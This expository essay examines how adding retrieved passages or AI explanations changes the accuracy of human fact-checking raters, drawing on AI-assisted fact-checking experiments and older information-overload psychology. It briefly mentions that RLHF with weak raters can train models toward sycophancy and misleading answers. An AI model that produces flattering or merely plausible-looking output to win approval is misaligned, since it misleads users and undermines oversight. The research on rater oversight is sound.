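# When More Evidence Lowers the Accuracy of Raters

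## What raters are shown and how their accuracy is measured

AI companies employ people, called raters, to check what their systems write. A rater reads an AI answer, or a single claim from it, and gives a verdict such as "accurate" or "inaccurate". Checking claims is slow, so researchers have built AI assistants that can search the web, pick out quotations, write an explanation and propose a verdict. In some experiments, this help makes raters more accurate. In others, raters spend longer and do no better, or they adopt the assistant's mistakes and become less accurate than people working alone.

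Developers need these verdicts for training as well as testing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people judge a model's outputs, and training then makes the model more likely to produce outputs like those they approved. If the raters cannot tell a false sentence from a true one, training rewards whatever looks true. According to *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), the likely results are misleading information and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Developers who hand the rating over to AI systems still depend on people, because they use human input to train the AI raters and human judgments to evaluate them.

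### One sentence, from search to verdict

Jain and colleagues, for example, ran an experiment with ten conditions that differed in how much of an assistant's output the raters saw. The items were 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained for fact-checking.

One sample display concerns a sentence about strawberries and vitamin C. The assistant splits the sentence into two claims: that strawberries are a source of the vitamin, and that they provide a significant portion of the recommended daily value. It then queries a search engine, and each query returns about five results with a short snippet from each page. From the snippets it selects word-for-word quotations as evidence passages, three in this case. A review of berries gives 5 to 50 mg per 100 g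 for fresh strawberries, a health page gives an adult's need as 40 mg a day, and a US Department of Agriculture entry lists 58.8 mg per 100 g. The assistant then writes an explanation for each claim, with numbered references to the passages, and attaches an AI verdict to each. The whole sentence counts as accurate only if every claim in it does.

The researchers ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted outputs, which left about 33. The overall AI verdict is the majority verdict among these, and the confidence score is the share that agreed with it. For the strawberries, the display reads "accurate", with high confidence (95%).

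All of this sits in a blue box above the sentence, under a warning that it could be misleading. The explanation and the AI verdicts come first, then the quotations, then the search results, so a rater who reads from the top sees the AI verdicts before any text from a source. This order matters even in this harmless example, because the explanation relies on the figure of 58.8 mg and leaves out the range in the berry review. At the low end of that range, 100 g of strawberries would supply an eighth of an adult's daily need. The AI verdict may well be right anyway, but a rater would have to read the quotations to notice that the figures vary.

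Raters may also do their own web searches. They then label the sentence "accurate", "inaccurate", "unsupported" or "disputed", or mark it as needing no assessment, and rate their confidence on a four-point scale. They can skip a sentence, though the instructions discourage it.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) used a simpler version. Eighty crowdworkers each judged 20 claims as true or false. The claims came from a collection that other people had written from Wikipedia to fool fact-checkers. Depending on the condition, a worker saw the claim alone or with ten Wikipedia paragraphs, an explanation by ChatGPT, both, or a contrastive explanation (two AI-written arguments side by side, one for each verdict).

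### What the measures capture

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match a reference label. In the DeepMind study, three raters with special training in fact-checking judged each sentence, and the majority verdict became the label. Accuracy there means agreement with better-trained people, so a rater who judges a sentence correctly is marked wrong if the majority erred. Accuracy also depends on how answers are coded. Jain and colleagues merged "unsupported" and "disputed" into "inaccurate" and scored "can't confidently assess" as a mistake, so a rater who admitted being unsure was penalized as much as one who guessed wrong. Some uses of AI have no reference label. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives relationship advice and career guidance as examples.

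Both teams also split accuracy by whether the AI was right, because a single average can hide opposite effects. The baseline, meaning accuracy without the assistance under test, needs the same split, because claims that an AI gets wrong tend to be hard for people as well. Si and colleagues' unaided workers got 61% right on the claims where ChatGPT's explanation reached the correct answer and 49% on the claims where it did not. A low score on claims the AI gets wrong is evidence of harm only if it is below the baseline for those same claims. Workers who saw the wrong explanations scored 35%, 14 points below that baseline.

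This split works even when raters never see the AI verdict, because the researchers know it. Jain and colleagues sorted items by the assistant's final verdict and acknowledge a weakness in doing so, since a wrong verdict can come with sound quotations.

Some researchers record minutes per claim and others count verdicts per paid hour. Either figure can be used to estimate how many verdicts an attention budget (the total rater time available) allows. Time per verdict is a poor measure of how careful raters are. Across all the conditions that Si and colleagues ran, the correlation between time and accuracy was about 0.1.

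The rater's confidence differs from the assistant's confidence score, and it is easy to read too much into it. Si and colleagues found that workers' average confidence in wrong verdicts was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, although workers with no evidence stayed suitably unsure. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and concluded that ratings of confidence and trust do not necessarily show whether people used the advice well.

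Agreement among raters does not measure accuracy, though it looks like a quality check. If five raters all accept the same wrong AI verdict, they agree perfectly. Showing every rater the same AI verdict can therefore raise agreement while accuracy stays the same or falls. Agreement among AI systems can also mislead people. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams that answered questions with AI help, the teams abandoned correct first answers 1.7% of the time overall, but more than 10% of the time when the AIs agreed on an incorrect answer.

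### Overreliance and underreliance

Overreliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and underreliance is failing to use it when it is right. Ibrahim and colleagues trace the distinction to a 1997 typology by Parasuraman and Riley, who called the two "misuse" and "disuse" of automation. They insist that both are behaviours, not attitudes. A rater can distrust an assistant and still follow it to save time.

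A rater who agrees with the AI may not be relying on it, since the rater might have reached the same verdict alone. To measure reliance, experimenters can show raters the AI material from the start and compare their accuracy with that of a separate group working without it. Raters are overrelying if they score below that group on the items the AI gets wrong, which is the test that Si and colleagues and Jain and colleagues both apply. Experimenters can also collect a first answer, reveal the AI's advice and let the rater revise, so that every change of mind is visible. Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used a sequence of this kind. But Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) note in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that many real jobs include no separate first answer, and that people may cling to one once they have given it.

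The sequence also allows a stricter definition, which Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023. It counts only the items where either the first answer or the AI's advice is correct, but not both. Under the looser, traditional definition, a rater who was wrong before seeing wrong advice, and stays wrong, has overrelied, even though the advice changed nothing. *AI, Take the Wheel* follows the stricter approach and reports that teams missed 3.9% of their chances to gain from the AI and gave up 1.7% of their correct first answers because of its advice. These percentages are shares of different totals, so they don't show which error lost the teams more answers.

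In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object that the usual definitions of reliance combine how often people follow the AI with how well they choose when to follow it. As a result, the same experiment can seem to show both underreliance and overreliance. If people with AI advice score higher than people alone but lower than the AI alone, that looks like underreliance, since they would have scored higher by following the AI every time. Yet when researchers count the individual errors in such experiments, they often find that most come from accepting wrong advice, which looks like overreliance.

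Guo and colleagues define the reliance level $\gamma$ as the probability that a person goes with the AI when the two disagree. By their definition, a person overrelies on the AI only if their $\gamma$ exceeds that of an ideal decision-maker with the same information. Let $R$ be the ideal decision-maker's expected score, $R^m$ the best score possible at the person's own $\gamma$, and $B$ the person's actual score. Then $R - R^m$ is the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely, and $R^m - B$ is the loss from following it on the wrong items. Telling people how accurate the AI is overall might correct the first loss, but reducing the second may require a closer look at individual cases.

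Schoeffer and colleagues illustrate the second loss with an example. An AI gives ten recommendations, seven of them right, and a person follows seven. If the person follows the seven right ones and overrides the three wrong ones, accuracy is 100%. If the person instead overrides three right ones, they follow four right ones and three wrong ones, and accuracy is 40%. The person follows 70% of the recommendations in both cases.

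### Overload, wrong steering and repetition

Added material can fail to help for at least three reasons. One is evidence overload, which here means a fall in accuracy that comes from the amount of material and would occur even if all of it were sound. Jain and colleagues suspect something like this happened in their debate condition, where raters saw two full AI outputs arguing for opposite verdicts and may have stopped reading. This is a conjecture, because they did not vary length separately.

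Material can also mislead raters. A short, fluent explanation of why a true claim is false takes little time to read but still lowers accuracy, as the drop from 49% to 35% among Si and colleagues' workers illustrates.

The added material can also repeat what raters already have. In that experiment, ChatGPT wrote its explanations from the same ten paragraphs that some workers could read, and Si and colleagues judged that the combination "might be redundant and inefficient". Guo and colleagues argue formally that an explanation contains no information beyond the case and the AI's advice, so an ideal decision-maker who has both learns nothing from it. Raters are not ideal decision-makers, and a good summary could still save them effort.

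In the cleanest cases, these failures have different effects. Overload should lower accuracy whether or not the AI is right, wrong steering should lower it only where the AI is wrong, and repetition should take up raters' time without changing their accuracy. Real data will often be messier. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that when a task demands more than people can process, they may rely on the AI's output without checking it. If so, too much text can cause overreliance, and the results will look like those of wrong steering.

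Many experiments are also hard to interpret because they change the kind of material raters see as well as the amount. In Si and colleagues' study, the ChatGPT explanation contained the AI verdict, and the Wikipedia paragraphs did not. Including the explanation added one short paragraph to roughly 1,900 words of reading, but it also introduced text by a different author and an answer to copy. If accuracy changes, the amount of text is the least likely cause. A study that adds an AI verdict therefore cannot show by itself that raters had too much to read. To show that, a study would have to add more passages of the same kind and quality, or keep the length fixed and change the contents.

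### When the gains outweigh the losses

Whatever the mechanism, the net effect on accuracy follows from simple bookkeeping. Schoeffer and colleagues start from the identity that final accuracy equals the share of items on which the person follows right advice plus the share on which they override wrong advice. To compare assisted raters with the baseline, let $p$ be the share of items on which the AI is right. Let $G$ be the gain in rater accuracy on those items, in percentage points, and $L$ the loss on the rest. The change in overall accuracy is

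$$pG - (1-p)L.$$

It is zero when $p = L/(G+L)$, and assistance raises accuracy only if the AI is right more often than that.

In a hypothetical case, an AI display raises raters' accuracy by 15 points on items where the AI is right and lowers it by 25 points on items where the AI is wrong. If the AI is right on 80% of items, overall accuracy rises by $0.8 \times 15 - 0.2 \times 25 = 7$ points. If it is right on 60%, overall accuracy changes by $0.6 \times 15 - 0.4 \times 25 = -1$ point. The display breaks even when the AI is right on $25/40$, or 62.5%, of items. If the loss $L$ on items where the AI is wrong is zero, any gain on the other items raises overall accuracy.

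$G$ and $L$ depend on the raters and the difficulty of the items as well as on the display, and $p$ depends on which items people rate. Under confidence-based routing, a developer accepts the AI verdict where the AI is confident and sends only the remaining items to people. If the confidence score is informative, the AI is right less often on those items, so a display that raises accuracy across the whole collection can lower it on the items people see.

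The formula also gives equal weight to verdicts gained and verdicts lost. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) describes a setting where the weights should differ. A community health worker who rejects a correct answer from a chatbot falls back on her training and her supervisors, while one who acts on an incorrect answer may give the wrong dose. If each loss counts double, the break-even point in the invented example rises from 62.5% to about 77%.

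## Theory and psychology experiments on how much information a judge can use

The idea that too much information can make people's judgments worse is much older than AI fact-checking assistants. Psychologists have tested it since the 1960s on clinicians, racing experts and sports fans, and economists have built it into models of investors and shoppers. In the usual account, accuracy follows an inverted U. It rises with the first few items of information, levels off, and then falls once there is more than a person can process. Several classic experiments did find that accuracy levels off. There is less evidence that it falls, and in one of the clearest cases it fell when researchers added only the names of the teams in a basketball game.

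### Falling benefits and rising costs

The account is based on two assumptions: each further item helps less than the one before, since later items tend to overlap with earlier ones, and each takes more effort, since the reader has to relate it to everything already read. Eventually, the effort of using another item outweighs its benefit.

Pernagallo and Torrisi (2019), in *A Theory of Information overload applied to perfectly efficient financial markets*, put this into a formula for an investor who must decide how much information, $i$, to use before buying a security. The investor expects to gain $W$ dollars with probability $\lambda(i)$ and to lose $L$ dollars otherwise. Working through the information has a cost, $\xi(i)$, in time and mental effort. The expected utility is

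$$E[U(i)] = \lambda(i)W - [1-\lambda(i)]L - \xi(i).$$

With more information, the probability $\lambda$ rises more and more slowly, while the cost $\xi$ starts at zero and rises faster and faster. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best stopping point $i^*$, where the gain from a little more information equals its added cost, $\lambda'(i^*)(W+L) = \xi'(i^*)$. If $i^*$ is less than the total available, a sensible investor leaves the rest unread, even though it is all free and relevant.

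The same reasoning applies to a rater. In the invented example below, a correct verdict earns 100 points, a wrong one earns nothing, and reading subtracts points.

| Passages read | Chance of a correct verdict | Cost of reading | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.5 | 69.5 |
| 2 | 80% | 2 | 78 |
| 3 | 85% | 4.5 | 80.5 |
| 4 | 87.5% | 8 | 79.5 |
| 5 | 88.75% | 12.5 | 76.25 |

This rater does best to stop after three passages, even though a fourth would make the verdict more likely to be correct. The last column follows an inverted U, but accuracy never falls. The same is true in Pernagallo and Torrisi's model, where $\lambda$ approaches 1 and the cost grows to infinity as information grows without limit. The model therefore explains why people leave useful information unread, but it does not show that information can make them wrong.

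Pernagallo and Torrisi's model also makes generous assumptions. It leaves out misleading information and noise, and its investors know roughly what a given amount of information will cost them and how much it will help, though $\lambda$ is the investor's own estimate of the odds and may not match the real ones. A rater in that position would never be hurt by a long list, because they would read the best three passages and ignore the others. Extra material can lower accuracy only if the rater can't tell which passages are worth reading or can't disregard the rest.

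Pernagallo and Torrisi cite a 1949 experiment as evidence that people have limited capacity. Participants had to say how many dots had flashed on a screen for a fifth of a second. They made no errors with up to five or six dots and did much worse with more. A rater reading text can go back to it, unlike someone shown a flash of dots, so we can't tell from this experiment how many passages are too many.

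The benefit of further reading may not fall steadily either. In *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*, Quan and Chin (2026) had people choose between two options by revealing pieces of information one at a time. In one version of the task, each piece was a little less useful than the last, so it made sense to stop once the gains became small. In another, the gains dipped and then climbed to their highest point, so the same stopping rule would make a person quit too early. In a third, the gains followed no pattern, and the best guide was the cost of searching. Checking a claim can easily resemble the version with the dip, because a rater may read several passages of general background before reaching the one figure that settles the matter.

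### Ten passages and time for three

A small model with invented numbers shows how sound material can lower accuracy. Suppose one passage is decisive for a claim and the rater has time to read three. Raters who read the decisive passage are right 90% of the time, and those who don't are right 55% of the time.

If the list has three passages, including the decisive one, the rater reads them all and is right 90% of the time. If it has ten and the rater picks three at random, the chance of reading the decisive one is only 30%, and expected accuracy is

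$$0.3 \times 90\% + 0.7 \times 55\% = 65.5\%.$$

The seven extra passages lower accuracy by 24.5 points, although none of them is false or misleading. This evidence overload can occur without fatigue or confusion. It requires only a time limit and a reader who can't tell the passages apart in advance.

Ranking the passages by relevance removes most of the loss. If the ranking puts the decisive passage among the top three 90% of the time, and the rater reads from the top, accuracy is $0.9 \times 90\% + 0.1 \times 55\% = 86.5\%$. The loss falls from 24.5 points to 3.5.

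The loss would also be smaller if several passages could each settle the claim, or if the rater skimmed all ten. If three of the ten are each enough, a rater who reads three at random finds at least one of them about 71% of the time, and accuracy is about 80%. If only one is decisive, skimming beats reading three at random when the rater notices that passage more than 30% of the time. This seems likely for a date or a number and less likely for a qualification halfway through a long paragraph.

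So far the list has always included the decisive passage, but in practice a short search may miss it. Suppose a search that returns three passages finds it 50% of the time, a search that returns ten finds it 80% of the time, and the other numbers stay the same.

| List | What the rater reads | Chance of reading the decisive passage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three passages | All three | 50% | 72.5% |
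| Ten, in random order | Three at random | 24% | 63.4% |
| Ten, ranked by relevance | The top three | 72% | 80.2% |

The longer search is now the best option or the worst, depending on the order of the results. It beats the shorter one if the ranking puts the decisive passage in the top three in more than 62.5% ($0.5/0.8$) of the cases where there is one.

The rater in the last row gains from the wider search, not from having passages four to ten on the screen. A display with only the top three would give the same 80.2%. The other seven matter only to a rater who has extra time or reason to distrust the ranking. That distrust may be justified, because the most relevant passages aren't necessarily the ones that settle the claim. A system that favours passages worded like the claim could rank a contradicting figure eighth because the source phrases it differently.

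### Experiments in which confidence rose and accuracy did not

In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave 32 judges, a mix of practising clinical psychologists and psychology students, a real patient's case history in four instalments. After each instalment, they answered the same multiple-choice questions about the patient's behaviour and attitudes. Each question had five options, so guessing would have averaged 20% accuracy. The judges' average accuracy stayed below 30% throughout, while their confidence rose from 33% to 53%. jasoncollins.blog's *Additional information*, a research summary, describes this pattern as accuracy reaching an early ceiling while confidence keeps growing.

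Paul Slovic found much the same with handicappers, experts who predict the results of horse races. He showed them a list of 88 variables about the horses and their past races and asked which 5, 10, 20 and 40 they would most like to have. They then predicted a series of races, first with five variables and then with more. According to jasoncollins.blog, they picked the winner of ten-horse races 17% of the time, whether they had five, ten or 40 variables. But they expected to be right 19% of the time with five variables, 24% with ten and more than 30% with 40.

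Individual results differed from the averages. As the eight handicappers received more information, three became less accurate, two became more accurate and three stayed the same. With so few people, these differences could be due to chance, or some experts may suffer from overload.

In his 1973 talk to investment researchers, *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, Slovic discussed how people drift from the policies they mean to follow, partly through random error and systematic bias. *Study of Horse Handicappers* (Big Al, 2020) reproduces a passage in which Slovic offers the racing study as an example of inconsistency. He says his real interest is "the stresses caused by information overload". The study was still under way, but he expected its results to apply to other fields where experts combine information.

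The handicappers' flat accuracy is weaker evidence of overload than it looks, because they saw their preferred five variables first and considered the later ones less useful. The other 35 may have added little information to the first five. In that case, overload did not reduce the experts' accuracy, and their only mistake was to think they were better informed.

*Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) reports three studies in which confidence increased more than accuracy as people received more information. The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011) describes one of them. People who knew a lot about college football predicted the winners of games without knowing which teams were playing. They started with six performance measures for each team, such as average yards gained,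 and received six more in each of four more rounds. Their accuracy rose from 63% with six measures to 67% with 30, while their confidence rose from 68% to 79%.

Accuracy rose slightly here, so there was no overload in the sense of a drop in accuracy, but people became worse at estimating their own error rate. With six measures, they expected to be wrong about 32 times in 100 and were wrong 37 times. With 30 measures, they expected 21 errors and made 33. If extra passages had the same effect on raters, a developer who asked raters for their confidence and rechecked only the doubtful verdicts would catch fewer of the mistakes.

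Tsai and colleagues conclude that people fail to allow for the limits on how well they can use additional information. Art Markman, the psychologist who wrote the Health Care Blog article, suggests another reason. Statistics never all point the same way, and the more there are, the easier it is for people to pick out those that fit the answer they already favour. Both explanations could be true, and Markman's would apply to a rater who has formed a view of a claim before opening the sources.

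Other studies also found that more information adds little to accuracy, so the finding does not depend on one laboratory or one sport. Levine and colleagues, for example, reported in 1975 that the amount of information had a negligible effect on decisions in a sampling task.

### Experiments in which accuracy fell

Hall, Ariss and Todorov (2007), in *The illusion of knowledge*, did find that extra information lowered accuracy. Participants predicted the results of professional basketball games from statistics such as each team's record, and half also learned the teams' names. Knowing the names made basketball fans more confident but made predictions less accurate, because people gave less weight to the statistics and tended to favour familiar teams against the odds. In a further experiment with real bets, fans who knew the names won less money but still believed the names had helped them.

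Two team names are too little information to exceed anyone's mental capacity. They did harm because of what they brought to mind, so this is a case of wrong steering. For raters, the closest parallel may be the name of a well-known website above a passage. The name can be useful, but it can also lead a rater to judge the source and skip the text.

Irrelevant facts can also weaken the effect of good evidence on a judgement. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley named this the dilution effect in 1981. In one of their experiments, social-work students judged how likely a man was to be a child abuser. Their judgements were less extreme when the incriminating facts about him were mixed with ordinary, irrelevant ones. Nisbett and his co-authors argued that the more ordinary details people learn about a man, the less he resembles their picture of an abuser.

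Averaging evidence instead of updating on it properly lets irrelevant passages change the rating. Suppose a rater with no opinion about a claim reads one passage that makes it 90% likely to be inaccurate, then two that have no bearing on it. By the rules of probability, the rater should stay at 90%. A rater who scores the passages separately as 90, 50 and 50 and averages the scores ends up at 63%.

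At 63% the rater would still call the claim inaccurate. Neutral passages can pull an average towards 50% but never past it, so dilution alone doesn't reverse a choice between two verdicts. It could still lower measured accuracy if a rater who is only 63% sure selects "can't confidently assess", which Jain and colleagues scored as a mistake. Passages that only mention the topic also may not feel neutral. If each one leaves the rater with a faint impression that the claim is right, equivalent to a 40% chance that it is inaccurate, five of them outweigh the decisive passage. The average of one 90% and five 40% ratings is about 48%, so the verdict becomes "accurate".

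Asking raters to justify their verdicts might not help. Tetlock and Boettger found in 1989 that people who expected to explain their predictions to someone else showed more dilution, apparently because they tried harder to use all the information they were given.

Dilution would make people less sure as material accumulates, but Oskamp, Slovic, and Tsai and colleagues all found that people became more sure. This is probably because the extra items in those three studies looked relevant, and the handicappers had even chosen their own. So the effect of a longer evidence list on a rater's confidence may depend on whether the added passages seem to be about the claim.

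The research that comes closest to showing the whole inverted U is about shopping. Jacoby, Speller and Kohn (1974) varied the number of brands and the amount of information about each, and found that people became worse at picking the best product when there was a lot of both. In a companion study, people spent less time on the information once the load passed a certain level. But adding brands also makes the task harder by chance alone, since someone choosing blindly finds the best of four brands 25% of the time and the best of twelve only 8%. Russo re-examined the results the same year and concluded that more information was better. Later research on the number of options is just as divided. A meta-analysis by Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010) put the average effect of offering more options near zero, with large differences between experiments.

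Adding passages also differs from adding options, because a rater who sees ten passages instead of three has more to read but still chooses among the same few verdicts. Another finding about consumers may apply better to raters. Pernagallo and Torrisi cite research by Agnew and Szykman (2005) in which people who knew little about finance became overloaded when choosing retirement investments and often settled for the default option. A rater who sees an AI verdict on the screen also has a default, and accepting it saves effort.

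### When more information helps or makes people less sure

More information can also reduce overconfidence. In an experiment published in 1986, people estimated quantities by giving ranges that they were 90% sure contained the true values. Their ranges were too narrow, as in earlier studies, but with more information they gave wider ranges and made more accurate predictions. This may be because giving a range forces people to think about how far off they might be, whereas the handicappers and football fans attached a percentage to a favourite they had already picked.

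The balance of the material also matters. Temple Law's *Of Course Half the Information Is Enough* describes an experiment in which people decided whether two schools should merge or stay separate. Those who read only the arguments for one side were significantly more confident in their initial decision than those who read both sides. Less information produced more confidence here, whereas Slovic and Tsai and colleagues found the opposite. Confidence may depend largely on how well the available facts fit together. People can usually fit further statistics into an existing story, but a strong argument for the other side is harder to fit in.

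Help with organizing information can also raise accuracy. In two experiments with 54 people each, Quan and Chin gave some participants an AI assistant that summarized the notes they took while searching, either as a short overview or with the details preserved. People with the assistant were more confident than people without it and made more accurate decisions, especially when the usefulness of the next piece of information was hard to predict. The overview seemed to reduce unnecessary searching, although the researchers describe this only as a pattern in the data. The summaries added text to the screen but contained only what participants had already read and chosen to write down. They gave no recommendation that participants could copy.

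Dickert and colleagues, in *The more the better?*, asked 90 people, some with legal training and some without, to judge whether the perpetrators in eight real criminal cases had acted with premeditation. Half received more information about the cases and half received less. Longer case descriptions provoked stronger emotional reactions. Participants with legal training agreed more often with the rulings of Germany's Federal Court of Justice, and this advantage did not depend on the amount of information. This suggests that expertise does not mainly protect people against overload, since such protection should have given trained participants a larger advantage with longer descriptions. However, eight cases may be too few to reveal a modest difference.

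Confidence can still be a useful signal of accuracy. In *Confident judgments of (mis)information veracity are more, rather than less, accurate* (Banerjee, Rocklage and colleagues, 2026), 503 people judged whether news headlines were accurate. People were more likely to be right about a headline when they were more confident about it, but those with more confidence in their abilities in general were less accurate. This is compatible with the older experiments, because extra information could raise a rater's confidence in all verdicts, including the wrong ones, while the rater remains surer of the easy items than of the hard ones. A developer could then still use confidence to rank one rater's verdicts on similar displays, but not to decide which of two displays works better.

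### How far racing and medicine resemble claim checking

The flat accuracy curve in Slovic's horse-racing study is a poor guide to what happens when raters get more sources. Sporting results are partly luck, so even a perfect analyst with all 88 of Slovic's variables would often pick the wrong horse, and a few good statistics may be enough to get close to the highest possible accuracy. Most factual claims have no such limit. If a chatbot gives a treaty's date as 1951 and the treaty itself carries another date, one passage is enough to show the error. The tenth passage on a list can therefore be worth far more than the first nine, while the fortieth variable about a horse is almost never worth far more than the earlier ones.

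Raters are also more likely than handicappers to be overloaded because their evidence takes longer to read. A football statistic is a single number in a table, and a fan knows at once what it measures. A rater may need a minute to read a retrieved passage before knowing whether it concerns the right person or the right year. The handicappers also chose their own variables, while raters depend on a search engine's choices. In the reading model above, the handicappers are like a reader who gets the top three passages, and the raters are like one who gets three at random.

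Oskamp's task resembles claim checking in that the judges worked from several pages of prose. But they had to infer how a patient had behaved from a description of his life that did not contain the answers. For a rater, the hard part is often finding and understanding a statement that does answer the question. Some claims are closer to Oskamp's task, such as a chatbot's statement about why a government fell, where the sources support several readings and a rater has to weigh them.

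Court cases are probably the best match among these experiments. The material is text, the question has a fixed set of answers, and accuracy means agreement with better-qualified people, as in Jain and colleagues' study. In this setting, training made a clear difference and the amount of information did not change that difference, which may be significant.

The older experiments are also limited as evidence about raters because participants in the studies by Oskamp, Slovic, and Tsai and colleagues judged the same case again each time they received more information. If they stuck to their first answers, that alone would keep accuracy flat while confidence grew. A rater who sees ten passages at once has no earlier answer to defend, so the seven extra passages could change the verdict more often than these experiments suggest, in either direction.

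## Fact-checking experiments that add passages, explanations or both

Si and colleagues tested how Wikipedia passages and ChatGPT's explanations affected fact-checking, both separately and together. They concluded that adding the explanation to the passages brought no extra benefit, but their figures can also be read differently. Compared with workers who saw only the passages, those who saw both did better where the explanation was right and worse where it was wrong, and their average accuracy may have been about four points higher.

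### Five displays for the same claims

The researchers kept only claims that take at least two separate Wikipedia sentences to check. A search model picked the ten best-matching paragraphs for each claim. These paragraphs contained every sentence needed for 81.5% of the claims, and at least one for 93%. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5, in the summer of 2023) wrote its explanations from the same paragraphs and was right on 78% of the 200 claims. Without the paragraphs, it was right on 59.5%, about the same as unaided workers.

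Sixteen workers used each display. The last two columns group the claims by whether ChatGPT's ordinary explanation was right, even for workers who never saw that explanation.

| Display | All claims | Explanation right | Explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |
| Contrastive explanation | about 69% | 73% | 56% |
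| Passages and explanation | about 77% | 87% | 43% |

The two approximate averages weight the split scores by 78% and 22%. For the other three displays, the same calculation gives results within two points of the averages that Si and colleagues report, so it is accurate enough for a rough comparison.

Workers took 1.0 minute per claim with the explanation, 2.5 minutes with the passages and 2.7 minutes with both. At those speeds, a worker would give about 59 verdicts an hour with the explanation and 24 with the passages, with nearly the same average accuracy.

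Workers showed no sign of evidence overload. Those who had both the passages and the explanation spent 1.7 minutes more on each claim than those who had only the explanation. They were just as accurate when the explanation was right and eight points more accurate when it was wrong, though that difference could be due to chance. If the passages had overloaded workers, accuracy should have fallen on both kinds of claim.

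However, the workers almost certainly did not read all ten passages. Doing so in two and a half minutes would mean reading about 740 words a minute, roughly three times as fast as most adults read. The display showed only the first passage in full, and workers had to click to expand the others. So the experiment tested the effect of having ten passages available, which demands less of workers than having to read all ten.

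Adding the explanation to the passages raised accuracy from 79% to 87% where the explanation was right and lowered it from 54% to 43% where it was wrong. One short paragraph of text is enough to produce this pattern of wrong steering.

In their written comments, workers who saw only an explanation and rejected a wrong one most often said that it contradicted itself (40.7%). For example, one claim was a joke-like paraphrase of the fact that the judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called the claim false, then gave a place of death in Massachusetts and a cemetery in the Bronx. Workers who also had the passages mostly used them to catch wrong explanations (63.5%).

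The passages caused some mistakes too. When workers who saw both passages and an explanation went against a correct explanation, they had usually misread the passages (38.1%) or found too little information in them (28.6%). One false claim was that the Bee Gees went on tour eleven times. ChatGPT listed the nine tours in its source paragraphs and concluded that these did not support the claim. A worker who noticed only "a couple" of tours in the passages judged the claim true.

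### Was there really no complementary benefit?

The break-even formula gives a first answer. Adding the explanation to the passages gained 8 points where it was right and lost 11 where it was wrong, so it pays if the explanation is right on more than

$$\frac{11}{8+11} \approx 58\%$$

of claims. ChatGPT was right on 78%, which puts the overall gain at $0.78 \times 8 - 0.22 \times 11 \approx 3.8$ points. That is the difference between about 77% and 73%. A developer who counts every error equally would therefore choose the combined display if these figures were exact.

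These figures are far from exact. Individual workers' accuracy in the group with passages had a standard deviation of 12 points. If the combined group had a similar spread, the 95% margin of error on a difference between two groups of 16 is nearly nine points, so the true effect of adding the explanation could be anything from a loss of about five points to a gain of about twelve.

The split scores are even less certain. The explanation was wrong on only four or five of each worker's 20 claims, or about 70 verdicts per display, so the fall from 54% to 43% is a difference of about eight verdicts. Si and colleagues found that the eight-point gain on the other claims was not significant ($p = 0.07$). They call the 11-point fall a drop but report no test of it. A rough calculation from their standard deviations puts it at about 1.4 standard errors, so it could also be due to chance.

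"No complementary benefit" should mean that the study did not detect one. With 16 people per group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 12 points. To have the same chance of detecting a four-point gain, it would have needed about 140 people per group.

The larger effects are better supported. Passages and explanations each raised accuracy by about 15 points over no help, and explanations clearly saved time. When the explanation was wrong, workers who saw only the explanation scored 19 points below those who saw only the passages, a difference of a little over two standard errors. They also scored below workers with no help, 35% against 49%, but this difference is less certain. Si and colleagues call it significant, but at about 1.7 standard errors it would be significant only in a one-sided test.

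The result also depends on whether the search found all the necessary evidence. ChatGPT's explanations were right on 80.4% of claims when the ten paragraphs contained all of it and on 67.6% when they didn't. Workers shown either the passages or the explanations also did worse when evidence was missing. The passages and the explanation tended to fail together because they came from the same search. A rater who reads the passages can notice when ChatGPT misuses them, but has little chance of catching a mistake caused by evidence the search missed.

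### Two opposing arguments

The contrastive explanation, which gave arguments for both verdicts, was meant to keep the speed of AI-written text without misleading workers. On claims where the ordinary explanation was wrong, workers who saw the contrastive one were right 56% of the time, compared with 35% for those who saw the ordinary one ($p = 0.009$). But on the other claims, their accuracy was lower, at 73% compared with 87%.

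Replacing the ordinary explanation with the contrastive one thus raised accuracy by 21 points on claims where the ordinary explanation was wrong and lowered it by 14 points where it was right. The switch would raise average accuracy only if the ordinary explanation were right less than 60% of the time. ChatGPT's explanations were right 78% of the time, so the switch lowered average accuracy by about six points. Workers given the contrastive explanation's two arguments also did no better on either set of claims than workers given the passages.

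In 41.8% of the comments on this display, workers said they had gone with whichever argument seemed stronger. This works if the wrong argument is visibly weak, but ChatGPT could often make it look strong. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins, when he is fifth. The argument for the claim repeated that he was third, and the argument against it gave his rank as fifth. Both cited Wikipedia, so a worker could not tell which was right without seeing the source.

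In another 26.9% of the comments, workers said the two arguments ended up agreeing. ChatGPT sometimes did not follow its instructions and called the claim true in both, or conceded the decisive fact while arguing the other way. This helped workers, but it depended on the model being unable to defend a falsehood or refusing to do so. A model that follows instructions more reliably might not provide this clue.

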